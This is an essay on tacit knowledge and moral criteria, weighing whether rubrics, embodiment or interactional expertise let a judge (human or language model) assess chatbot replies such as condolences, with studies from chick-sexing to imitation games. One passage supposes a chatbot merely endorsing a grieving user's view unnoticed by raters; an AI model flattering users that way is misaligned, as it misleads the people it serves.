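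Other replies concern step 4. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, observe that all the possible tin openers form a group that can't be picked out in the terms of physics, which don't include purpose. On McDowell's view, the acts may be united by our responses to them. Tsu's example is a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer may recognise as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they were pious.

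These replies weaken the argument somewhat. Rosch's and Horty's accounts show that a learner can judge new cases without having found a feature common to all the old ones. But "similar enough to a typical bird" is also a pattern, and so is "flies, unless it is a penguin or an ostrich". The pattern in tin openers is clear once one knows what tins are for. Even if the pattern in pious acts depends on people's responses, someone who understands those responses can learn to predict them. Garfield's objection assumes that whatever people can learn must be simple, which Polanyi's example of familiar faces makes doubtful. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore probably right that there is something to learn, although they have not shown that it can be stated in purely natural terms.

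### Learnable and short

Much of this debate treats three different claims as one: that a pattern exists, that someone can learn it from examples, and that someone can state it briefly. A well-made cipher follows a pattern whose key fits on one line, but nobody can work out the key from scrambled messages. By contrast, children and small neural networks learn to recognise a handwritten 4 from examples, although no short definition covers all the ways people write it.

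*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the term "surveyable standard" for a standard of limited length and complexity. It presents small neural networks that classify moral cases, and uses them to question Dancy's suggestion that such networks help explain how people could classify situations as his particularism requires. If such a network classifies new cases correctly, there was a pattern to learn, but this does not show that anyone could write a surveyable standard that classifies them equally well.

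The argument from learning supports the claims that a pattern exists and that people can learn it. Sibley and McDowell give reasons to doubt that anyone can state the pattern briefly in neutral words. These positions are compatible, and McDowell himself describes how people pass on an ability that no formula captures. A teacher tells or shows the pupil what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to new ones. McDowell finds this remarkable, but thinks it would be no less remarkable if the pupil had to guess a universal formula from so little teaching. Researchers can measure how much accuracy is lost when written criteria replace a learned pattern.

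### Using the word instead of defining it

A developer who cannot define "cruel" can still write "reject the reply if it is cruel". Suppose a chatbot has drafted this answer to the woman who let her father's call ring: "Most people would have picked up." The sentence contains no insult, threat or mockery, and it may be true. It could easily pass a checklist of forbidden features, but anyone who has the concept of cruelty will reject it. Sibley's critic relies on a shared concept in much the same way when she simply tells her companion to notice how delicate the drawing is.

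This works only with a reader who has the concept. McDowell says that any attempt to put a conception of how to live into words will need examples with an "and so on", addressed to a hearer who has "cottoned on". But the hearer doesn't have to agree with the conception, because McDowell says we can understand why a virtuous person acts as she does if we "share, or at least comprehend" her sense of which facts stand out. A historian, for example, can learn what a vanished aristocracy counted as dishonourable and sort new cases accordingly, without sharing its sense of dishonour.

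The outsider in the shapelessness argument has only non-evaluative descriptions of acts to work from. A language model has trained on text in which people call things cruel and argue about it, so it can probably follow the instruction in ordinary cases. Its concept of cruelty may still differ from the developer's in borderline cases, such as whether an honest answer to a direct question can be cruel. The developer can add a sentence about honest answers, and that sentence may use the word "cruel" again because it is correcting a model that already has most of the concept.

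### A proof about harm

Young (2025) claims to prove in *What is Harm?* that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system, whether through explicit rules, learned preferences or more data. If the proof worked, it would establish the philosophers' case mathematically.

It uses two quantities from information theory. Let *O* be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let *I* be the information in the specification. The entropy *H(O)* measures, in bits, how uncertain the classification is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information *I(O;I)* measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that

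*I(O;I) < H(O)*,

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof has two steps. First, the truth about harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. Second, a perfect specification would determine *O* completely and make the two quantities equal, which contradicts the first step.

The second step is sound. By a standard identity, *I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)*, where *H(O|I)* is the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. This uncertainty is never negative, so the mutual information can never exceed the entropy, and the two are equal exactly when no uncertainty remains. The argument therefore depends on the first step. That step assumes that something other than the document determines what is harmful, which is plausible. It also assumes that the document must therefore lack some of the information, but this restates the conclusion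 and does not follow from the plausible premise. If someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note, yet the note contains the whole bit. Similarly, which numbers are even does not depend on any textbook, but "divisible by two" specifies them completely.

Young's other arguments use "semantic entropy," a measure of how much people's meanings for a word vary. If half of people use "harm" only for physical injury and half also include distress, the word's semantic entropy is one bit. Young conjectures that no system can guarantee alignment with the truth about a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. To support this, Young infers from *H(O) > 0* that the specification must fall short, but the coin is a counterexample to that inference too. A developer can also remove the ambiguity by stating which meaning she intends, although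 people who use the other meaning may object.

Young bases two further conjectures on theorems. The first is that an agent cannot fully trust its own criteria for alignment. Young argues this from Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. But a system may read "harm" correctly even if it cannot certify its reading. The second is that no finite process of learning can yield a complete model of an ambiguous concept. Young argues this from the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns guarantees that hold whatever the truth turns out to be. But children learn the word "harm" from finitely many cases without such a guarantee.

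Young also proposes measuring safety by the ratio *I(O;I)/H(O)*, where a higher score means a better-aligned system. But a system that labelled every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful would score a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would recover the truth.

The paper concedes that its proof depends on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge. Its conclusion would require a premise about harm in particular, for instance that harm has endlessly many exceptions that can't be derived from anything shorter than a full list of them. Particularists believe something like this about morality as a whole, but information theory gives no reason to think they are right.

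## Must a judge have lived in a human body?

A developer who writes "reject the reply if it is cruel" relies on a reader that already has the concept of cruelty. Someone who believes that criteria come from experience may object that a language model understands this concept only superficially at best, because it has never felt pain or lost anyone. On this view, rewording the rule cannot make up for the model's never having lived a human life in a human body.

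Having a body could help a judge predict a verdict, and it could also make the judge one of the people whose verdict counts. Suppose a restaurant wants to know whether its soup is too salty. A chemist who has lost her sense of taste can measure the salt, look up which bowls past diners sent back, and predict very well which ones tonight's diners will send back. But the diners decide whether the soup is too salty, however well she predicts their verdict. If they happily finish a bowl she expected them to reject, her prediction was wrong.

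### Attending from the body

Polanyi always counted bodily states that we hardly notice among the particulars we rely on while attending to a whole. Héder (2026), in *Knowing your robot*, gives the example of swimmers, most of whom keep extra air in their lungs to float better, though few are aware of it. Polanyi extended the idea to tools. A blind man who walks with a stick attends to the kerb at its tip, not to the pressure on his palm. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, explains that a trained scientist "dwells" in a theory in much the same way. Presumably a person who judges condolences dwells in her own losses. She relies on them while attending to the reply in front of her, and she could not list what they contribute, just as the blind man could not list the pressures on his hand.

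Polanyi also described how medical students learn to read X-rays of the lungs. In Héder's retelling, the professor could not state what to look for and spoke in seemingly vague terms. The students learned by looking at the images while he talked, then showed what they had learned on images whose contents were already confirmed. Smith adds that what the novices saw depended on what the expert told them, and that they understood his words only as they began to see. Smith includes reading medical scans among the tasks at which he expects narrow AI will always fail.

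That expectation does not follow from Polanyi's account, and it looks wrong. Neural networks trained on labelled X-rays now recognise many of the signs that radiologists look for. They learned from images and confirmed answers, as the students did, but without having bodies. Polanyi explains how a person gets from clues to a whole, which leaves open whether something that uses different clues can reach the same verdicts. Héder accepts Polanyi's account and still argues that robots can perform tasks like riding a bicycle.

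### Skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1967 onwards that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. With his brother Stuart, he described how people acquire a skill. A learner driver follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. An experienced driver responds to the whole situation, including the engine and the road. Dreyfus called this skilled coping. He thought the expert no longer uses the learner's rules at all, even quickly or unconsciously. As evidence, the brothers had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read to him at about one per second while he played at five seconds a move. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums left him little attention for working out moves.

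Dreyfus also thought that reflection could destroy a skill. Chuck Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees, began to think about his easy throws to first base and could no longer make them reliably. In 2005 Dreyfus used such cases against McDowell, who holds that human perception is entirely conceptual. If experts respond to situations without concepts, an expert who tries to explain her judgment has to describe something that was never in conceptual form.

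McDowell replied that Dreyfus wrongly assumes that people use concepts only when they stand back and deliberate. On McDowell's view, what a person perceives is already in a form that she could think about, even if she has no word for it. She can pick out an aspect of it and name it. A reader who points to the five suggestions for the bereaved woman and says "that, just there" has picked out such an aspect, and could then call it "tidying up". Knoblauch's trouble shows that thinking about a throw can interfere with it, but the throw may still have had aspects he could think about.

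If McDowell is right, an expert can in principle find words for whatever she responds to, one aspect at a time. But he does not claim that "tidying up" will mean anything to someone who has never noticed the fault. Dreyfus's examples give little reason to think that a judge needs a body. A second baseman needs an arm, but computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997. Choosing between two typed replies seems closer to chess than to baseball, at least physically.

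### What Mary learned

Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment helps explain what experience adds. Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later changed his mind. A defender of tacit criteria can use the story without accepting that conclusion, because Mary still lacked something after reading everything there was to read.

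David Lewis, in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), agreed that no lesson would have prepared Mary for seeing red but denied that she learns a new fact when she sees it. On his account, she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise red. Earl Conee objects that a person with no visual imagination would still know what red is like while staring at a tomato. Lewis's answer also faces a problem if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, because Mary would then learn a fact in gaining these abilities.

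Whatever the answer, before she left the room Mary could have used an instrument that measures light and a record of what people say about colours to sort tomatoes more consistently than most shoppers. With enough records, she could probably also have predicted which curtains they would call garish. The instrument would substitute for one of Lewis's abilities, recognising red by sight.

Imagination also helps a judge predict how a user will react. A woman who has lost a parent can read a reply, imagine receiving it, notice that she winces, and predict that the bereaved user will wince too. This is quick and requires no rubric. A reader without the experience has to rely on other evidence, such as what bereaved people have written about the letters they received. Imagination can also mislead, since a man who wanted to be left alone when his father died may expect everybody to want that. Experience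 gives a judge a good way to predict how others will react, but Mary's story gives no reason to think it is the only way.

### When the reaction is the evidence

Mitts (2026) argues that when a reply is meant to support someone, a human's feeling of being supported is itself the evidence that it worked, while a rubric measures a proxy. A high mark for naming the right emotion, for example, records something that often goes with feeling supported. If the woman whose father died feels lectured by a reply with full marks, the marks give her no reason to think she is wrong about how she feels. This argument does not depend on how well a machine predicts.

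Breaking the task into steps that are easy to check makes it easier for a machine to apply the standard, but the people who receive the replies still decide whether it is the right standard. An engineer might check whether a reply answers the doubt in the message, leaves out what the woman already knows, and includes a question about her father. Such a list might predict the woman's reaction very well. But the engineer has to find out from the reactions of bereaved people whether she has chosen the right checks, and if they dislike replies that pass every check, she will change the list.

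Pain is a similar case. In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott discusses the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which asks patients to choose words for the quality of their pain. "Throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating" describe a sensation that comes and goes rhythmically, and some groups of words give reliable clues to the cause. A doctor who has never had the pain can learn to use these clues, and a program could too, but neither can overrule the patient about how much it hurts.

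Mitts's point gives authority only to the person whose feeling is at stake. The reader who compares the two replies is not the bereaved woman, so when the reader winces, she is predicting the woman's reaction, as a machine does when it assigns a score, and either may be wrong. Having a body does not by itself make the reader's verdict count, and it may not be what gives a verdict authority in other cases either. A maintainer's verdict on a patch counts because the project has given her the decision, and mathematicians' verdicts on elegance count, if they do, because mathematicians belong to the community that uses the word.

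The bereaved woman's own feeling also answers only some questions conclusively. Like the lay raters in *What Users Cannot See*, she might not notice that a chatbot is merely endorsing her view, and might feel well supported by it. If the developer wants to know whether she is coping better a year later, her feeling tonight is a proxy for that too.

### Learning from talk alone

Collins thinks that people can acquire a community's judgments without its bodily practice. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without having such a body. Wittgenstein had remarked that we would not understand a lion that could talk. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) repeats Collins's reply, from a review of Dreyfus. Lions living among themselves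 would not have our concept of a chair, since their knees do not bend as ours do. But if people raised a lion cub that had the potential for conversation, it would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to talk about them.

Collins also used a human example, from the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine was almost totally disabled from birth yet, by Sacks's account, completely fluent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had used her case against Dreyfus. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back. She also had a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies, so her case is stronger evidence about people than about computers.

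Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the mastery of a field's language and judgments that someone gains by talking with its practitioners. This expertise does not enable her to do what they do, but Collins and Evans claim that her technical judgments can be as good as a practitioner's. The boldest version of their claim, which they call the strong interactional hypothesis, holds that a person with only interactional expertise could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test of language alone.

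Comparing two typed replies is a test of this kind, so the hypothesis is relevant to the case of the grieving user. It is hard to test, because somebody who fails may have spent too little time with the practitioners, and somebody who passes may have picked up some of the practice along the way. Collins and Evans admit that both factors are hard to control, and they now think the hypothesis needs modifying because some congenital conditions affect early brain development.

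### Imitation games

Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with a version of the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge from a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has mastered the group's way of talking.

Judges could not pick out colour-blind people who posed as people with normal colour vision. The researchers explain, in a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), that colour-blind people have spent their lives hearing colour perceivers talk. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note, did much worse when they posed as people who have it. Neither group had the sensation they were talking about, but people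 with perfect pitch are rare, so those without it have had little chance to learn how they talk. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which describes these experiments, draws the same contrast between well-socialised speakers, whom judges could not distinguish from practitioners, and poorly socialised ones, whom they could.

The researchers then tested the hypothesis with blind players, expecting it to fail, and Collins and Evans report their surprise that it did not. Blind players were better at posing as sighted than sighted players were at posing as blind. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) criticize the analysis for treating results as independent although some people had played several roles.

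Their own version had mixed results. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to describe aloud what they would notice and decide. Each person did this once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read the 32 transcripts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Arsal and colleagues measured the judges' success by *d′*, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges tell genuine descriptions from pretended ones more reliably. The table also converts each value into the share of answers a judge would get right if they had no bias towards "genuine" or "pretended".

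| Judges | Spotting sighted people posing as blind | Spotting blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Sighted specialists who help blind people get about | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Only the 0.24 result was statistically compatible with guessing. Arsal and colleagues had predicted that blind pretenders would also fool the sighted judges, but the pretenders did not. Blind and sighted judges were each better at spotting people who posed as members of their own group. This counts against the strong interactional hypothesis, since blind people have heard sighted people talk all their lives.

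This evidence is not decisive. The blind speakers were 47 years old on average and the sighted ones 27, while most of the sighted judges came from a university's participant pool and were about 21, so they may have noticed who talked like a student. The judges also could not ask questions, which is how judges in the original game probe a pretender. Even at 63% accuracy, a judge gets more than a third of the transcripts wrong, so a lifetime of conversation evidently taught the blind speakers most of what sighted people say about crossing a road.

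Collins was the subject of the best-known games. He had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, but he could not do their calculations or build their equipment. In the first game, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and another specialist seven technical questions. Nine others read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

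A second game in 2015 included comparison groups. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, reports that a Cardiff professor set eight new questions, such as which sources of noise an underground detector would avoid. Collins answered them, as did three specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four other specialists marked all 72 answers in random order, with a maximum of 32 points per person. The specialists averaged 27 and Collins scored 25. The other physicists averaged 19, hardly better than the social scientists' 17. Years of practice in a neighbouring science therefore helped much less than long conversation with specialists.

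Most of this measures how well somebody talks, but the reader of the two replies has to recognise a good one. Collins also marked the answers, giving the specialists an average of 23, the other physicists 13 and the social scientists 11. The specialists' own marks put the groups in the same order, with a smaller gap below the top group. Two ordinary social scientists gave all the groups similar marks. Collins could therefore tell good answers from bad ones although he had never practised the physics. This is a single case, however, and he organised the test and reported it himself.

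In one of his errors, Collins marked the specialists down on the underground detector because he thought the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view when he was closest to the field, but by 2015 the physicists were more worried about tiny seismic ripples in the ground. Collins missed this change because he was attending only about one meeting a year.

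### What a language model has not heard

Language models have read more talk than any human, which should put them in a good position to judge if talk is enough, but Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that they have read the wrong kind. New scientific knowledge develops in conversation within small groups of experts, and much of it reaches print late or never. Their example is a fringe paper by a physics professor that criticised the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. One specialist called it professionally done, but the specialists Collins consulted all decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had achieved little, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and attacks on relativity of this type were long out of date.

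The specialists could state these reasons, and a model with access to publication records could check several of them. Collins and Thorne reply that the reasons do not determine where to draw the line, and that a purely statistical test of relevance would exclude every radical new idea at the start. Physicists know that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, and they weigh that risk against their time. This account of how the physicists decide is plausible, but Collins and Thorne do not test whether models sort such papers badly.

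The obstacle they describe is a lack of access to conversations, which a human outsider also faces despite having a body. They accept that models able to handle speech could one day listen to the experts' conversations, but think such a model would also need a structured introduction to physics as a whole, like the one a student gets. The obstacle seems smaller for condolence, because bereaved people have written a great deal about what others said to them. Soldiers, by contrast, often will not talk about the front line to people who were not there, so there may be too little talk about such experiences for anyone to learn from.

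### Colour without sight

People blind from birth know a good deal about colour. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child, Kelli, who understood that objects, but not ideas, have colours, and that she would have to ask a sighted person what colour a thing was. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) asked people how similar colours were, sometimes showing them the colours and sometimes only naming them. Colour-blind people who confused the reds and greens they were shown still judged the names much as people with normal vision did. This fits colour-blind people's success in the imitation game.

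But this knowledge is uneven. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults what animals look like and found less agreement about colour than about shape or texture. This is surprising if blind people learn appearances by remembering descriptions, because colour is easy to put into words. The researchers suggest that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. In a later study, Kim and other colleagues found that blind adults knew the colours of particular objects less well than sighted adults did, but understood well why things have the colours they do. Both groups expected two samples of an unfamiliar natural kind to share a colour.

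Language models show a similar mixture. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were. The ratings correlated with people's, and those for colour reproduced the familiar colour wheel. Xu and colleagues (2025) had models rate more than 4,000 words on scales that people had already used. The models agreed well with people on features such as how pleasant a word is, but less on how much people experience a thing through the senses, and least on how much it involves movements of the hand, the foot or other parts of the body. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

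The models in that study are several generations old, but the pattern makes sense. People seldom write down which muscles they use to open a jar. A text-trained model might therefore misjudge instructions for a physiotherapy exercise, and perhaps a description of a shoe that pinches. The result is much weaker evidence that it would misjudge condolences, since the models did well on emotion scales.

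Trott doubts that tests of this type could ever establish what language leaves out. To test a text-only model, a researcher has to pose the task and accept the answer in words. Trott argues that if a task can be posed and answered this way, some solution to it could in principle be learned from text, even if people solve it by drawing on their bodies. Choosing between the two typed replies is such a task. But the argument shows only that a solution could exist. In the extreme case, it might be a huge table of right answers, which would fail on any pair not in the table. Trott agrees that whether an actual model predicts verdicts on new pairs remains an empirical question.

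Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, suggest that a judge without a body would need grounding instead, meaning a consistent link between symbols and something outside them. They argue that an agent can have this without a physical presence, though they concede that physical intuition may require a body. They also exclude emotion from their definition of intelligence, so they do not claim that such an agent would feel anything on reading a condolence. One of their examples of grounding is training on human preferences, which could enable a model to predict how bereaved people will react. But the preferences have to come from people whose reactions count, and somebody has to collect new ones when those reactions change.

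## Can experts say what they judge by?

Most people will readily say what they judge by, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that they are often wrong. In one of their studies, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered.

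People also name influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

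Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people work out what would plausibly have caused their reaction and report that, rather than looking back at what went on in their minds. As evidence, they note that people who had only read about an experiment explained the participants' reactions much as the participants themselves did. If this is right, an expert's stated reasons may be no more than what anyone familiar with her field would expect her to say. A rubric based on them could include considerations that never affect her verdict and leave out some that do.

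They also admit that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not rule out that people could report accurately, for example if someone alerted them beforehand. The stockings are also an odd test of expertise, because they did not differ in quality and people can hardly give a good reason for an arbitrary choice.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports a series of experiments in which participants chose repeatedly between homes to rent, or between films, after being told to notice how they were choosing. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each attribute, and compared this with the weights they reported. For homes, the correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For films it was 0.57. A group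 of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. Other people, who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, were worse at working out the weights. The choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation as these observers' estimates for homes, and five times as much for films. This difference is hard to explain if people understand their own choices only through theories that any observer could apply.

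But the researchers had listed the attributes for the participants. A renter who sees size and location on a screen can say that size matters more to her, but someone comparing two replies to a bereaved woman has no such list. The participants were also less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. When they chose between homes, only about 35% correctly reported which simplifying shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with 17% expected from guessing. People may therefore be better at saying how much a consideration matters to them than at thinking of it unprompted. If so, a developer will learn more by showing an expert twenty possible criteria and asking which ones matter than by asking her to state her rule.

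### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Asking people for their reasons can also change their judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate strawberry jams, and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they chose their university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of the students who wrote about their major correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for the students who wrote about the jam.

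One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, even if it had little to do with their first reaction. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people can change their attitude because a reason against it happens to come to mind. They concede that the change is not always harmful, since the new attitude may be better informed.

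The experiment is widely retold, but it supports less than people take from it. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they had to rely on memory. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, although five is too few to settle anything. The MIT Press Reader also points out that expert tasters may have words for distinctions that the students couldn't name. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when untrained people explain their tastes, but it doesn't show that the experts would have judged worse if they had given reasons, or that their reasons would have been wrong.

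Polanyi used faces as an example of something we know but cannot describe. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so 31 laboratories jointly repeated the experiment. Zwaan (2014), in *Verbal overshadowing*, recounts that an error in the protocol put two of the tasks in the wrong order, and the laboratories had to run a second version. The error was informative because the two versions gave different results. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) found that people who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to pick him out than people who had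 not described him, while those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, considers the existence of the effect settled.

The effect is real, but it concerns memory for one face seen briefly. Someone comparing two typed replies can explain what is wrong with one and then reread it. The experiment also did not measure how well another person could have identified the robber from the description, which is what matters for conveying a criterion.

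### What surgeons leave out

Experts often leave out much of what they know even when they are trying to teach it. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review of medical training, reports that doctors who describe a procedure to novices typically omit about 70% of the decisions it requires. Cognitive task analysis is a way to recover these decisions, in which an interviewer takes the expert through the task and asks what she does, decides and notices at each point. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, tested whether such interviews could add to surgeons' usual teaching. The review reports that such interviews brought out 22% more steps on average than unprompted teaching.

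Calculating the 70% required a written list of the decisions that the teachers left out. Researchers make such lists by interviewing surgeons, so surgeons can state these decisions when somebody asks the right questions. The figure is therefore evidence of what earlier sections called the speaker's limit, and not, as people sometimes claim, proof that expertise is beyond words. We cannot use it to work out how many further decisions, if any, no surgeon mentioned in an interview.

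Lists made in this way seem to help learners. The review cites a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis outperformed other training by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way does better than about 81% of those taught in other ways. Some of the other evidence is weaker. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* includes five studies that found improved knowledge after the training but had no control group. Most courses would probably improve students' knowledge, so these studies don't show that this kind of training works better than others.

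Knowing the steps of an operation is also different from recognising a good result. A trainee who has learned when to stop and check for bleeding may still not recognise what she is supposed to see.

### Fifty-five million chicks

Chick-sexing, often cited as a skill that experts can't put into words, depends on recognizing a visual difference. Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, long before the sexes look different from the outside. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent with her fingers and looks at a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. Professionals can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The psychologist Irving Biederman tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference in a published set of photographs, but he couldn't, and neither could nearly all the colleagues he asked.

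For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. By comparing the circled parts, the researchers themselves worked out that the male bead bulges outwards, while the female bead is flat or curves inwards. They drew the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

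They then tested whether they could pass this on. Thirty-six students and university staff with no experience of chick-sexing judged 18 photographs, nine of each sex, without feedback. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet. It explained how to find the bead, near the ends of two large lobes at the bottom of the picture. It described and sketched a male bead as round and full "like a ball or watermelon", and a female one as either flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The novices then judged the photographs again in a different order. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, judged them too.

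The photographs came from an article about unusual types of chick, so Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated what each group would score if the types were as common as in real flocks.

| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Correct when weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

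Novices who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. Novices who read the sheet also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Across the photographs, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The shared mistakes are better evidence than the scores, because they suggest the sheet conveyed something close to what the professionals were using.

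The test used photographs, so it doesn't show that a minute's reading made anyone better than a professional at the job itself. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure of her fingers and watch how the bead changes. In one of the photographs, a hollow looks like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices could have done the job, which also takes skilled hands. The two researchers also worked out their rule from the test photographs, so it might do less well on new ones. The sheet included sketches, so the novices were not relying on words alone.

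The rule also leaves out the part of the skill that professionals take longest to learn. The sexers estimated that they had needed between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, but two to six years to reach their best, because they had to learn many rare types. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates a sexer made money only if she was right more than 97.2% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would have owed the hatchery $2.60 for every hundred chicks. The sheet took novices most of the way from guessing to expert performance, but not far enough to earn a living at the job.

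None of the sexers remembered seeing simple diagrams like these during their training (Thornton notes that other sexers did learn from diagrams). Some of them described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could put some of what they saw into words. But a beginner can't use these words without knowing which of the many bumps in the picture is supposed to be round.

### A formula for the judge

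Researchers can sometimes work out what a judge goes by without asking her anything. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed describing a judge by a formula that adds up the features of a case, each multiplied by a weight:

*judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e*

The *x*'s are the features, the *b*'s are weights chosen to fit her past judgments as closely as possible, and *e* is whatever the weighted sum misses. Hoffman stressed that such a formula can reproduce her judgments without describing how she thinks.

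A formula fitted to an expert's predictions can be more accurate than the expert. Suppose a counsellor reads six chatbot replies to bereaved users and predicts how supported each user will say they felt, out of ten. The formula uses only the number of pieces of unrequested advice in each reply. The best fit to her predictions is 8 minus that number.

| Reply | Pieces of unrequested advice | Her prediction | Formula | User's rating |
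|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Her predictions are wrong by 1 point on average, and the formula's by two thirds of a point. Nobody used the users' ratings to build the formula. It does better only because it applies her own rule the same way every time. She was right to depart from it for A and B, where she must have noticed something it leaves out. But she was wrong to depart from it for C and D, and gained nothing by it for E and F. If all her departures had been like those for A and B, she would have beaten the formula easily.

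Lewis Goldberg tested this on real judges in 1970. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at the scores of 861 patients on a personality questionnaire and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas fitted to their judgments did slightly better, averaging 0.31, even though each was derived entirely from one psychologist's judgments. Robyn Dawes reported in 1979 that a formula that gave every score the same weight reached 0.34 on the same patients. The useful part of the psychologists' knowledge was apparently which scores to look at and which diagnosis a high value on each suggested, and this can be written down in a few lines.

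These results need careful interpretation when correctness depends on human judgment. The patients' diagnoses did not depend on what the 29 psychologists thought. But if a maintainer's verdict is what makes a patch acceptable, a formula can at most apply her usual standard more consistently than she does. Someone must also turn each case into numbers before a formula can use it, and that can take judgment too. For example, counting the pieces of unrequested advice in a reply takes a reader who can tell advice from sympathy.

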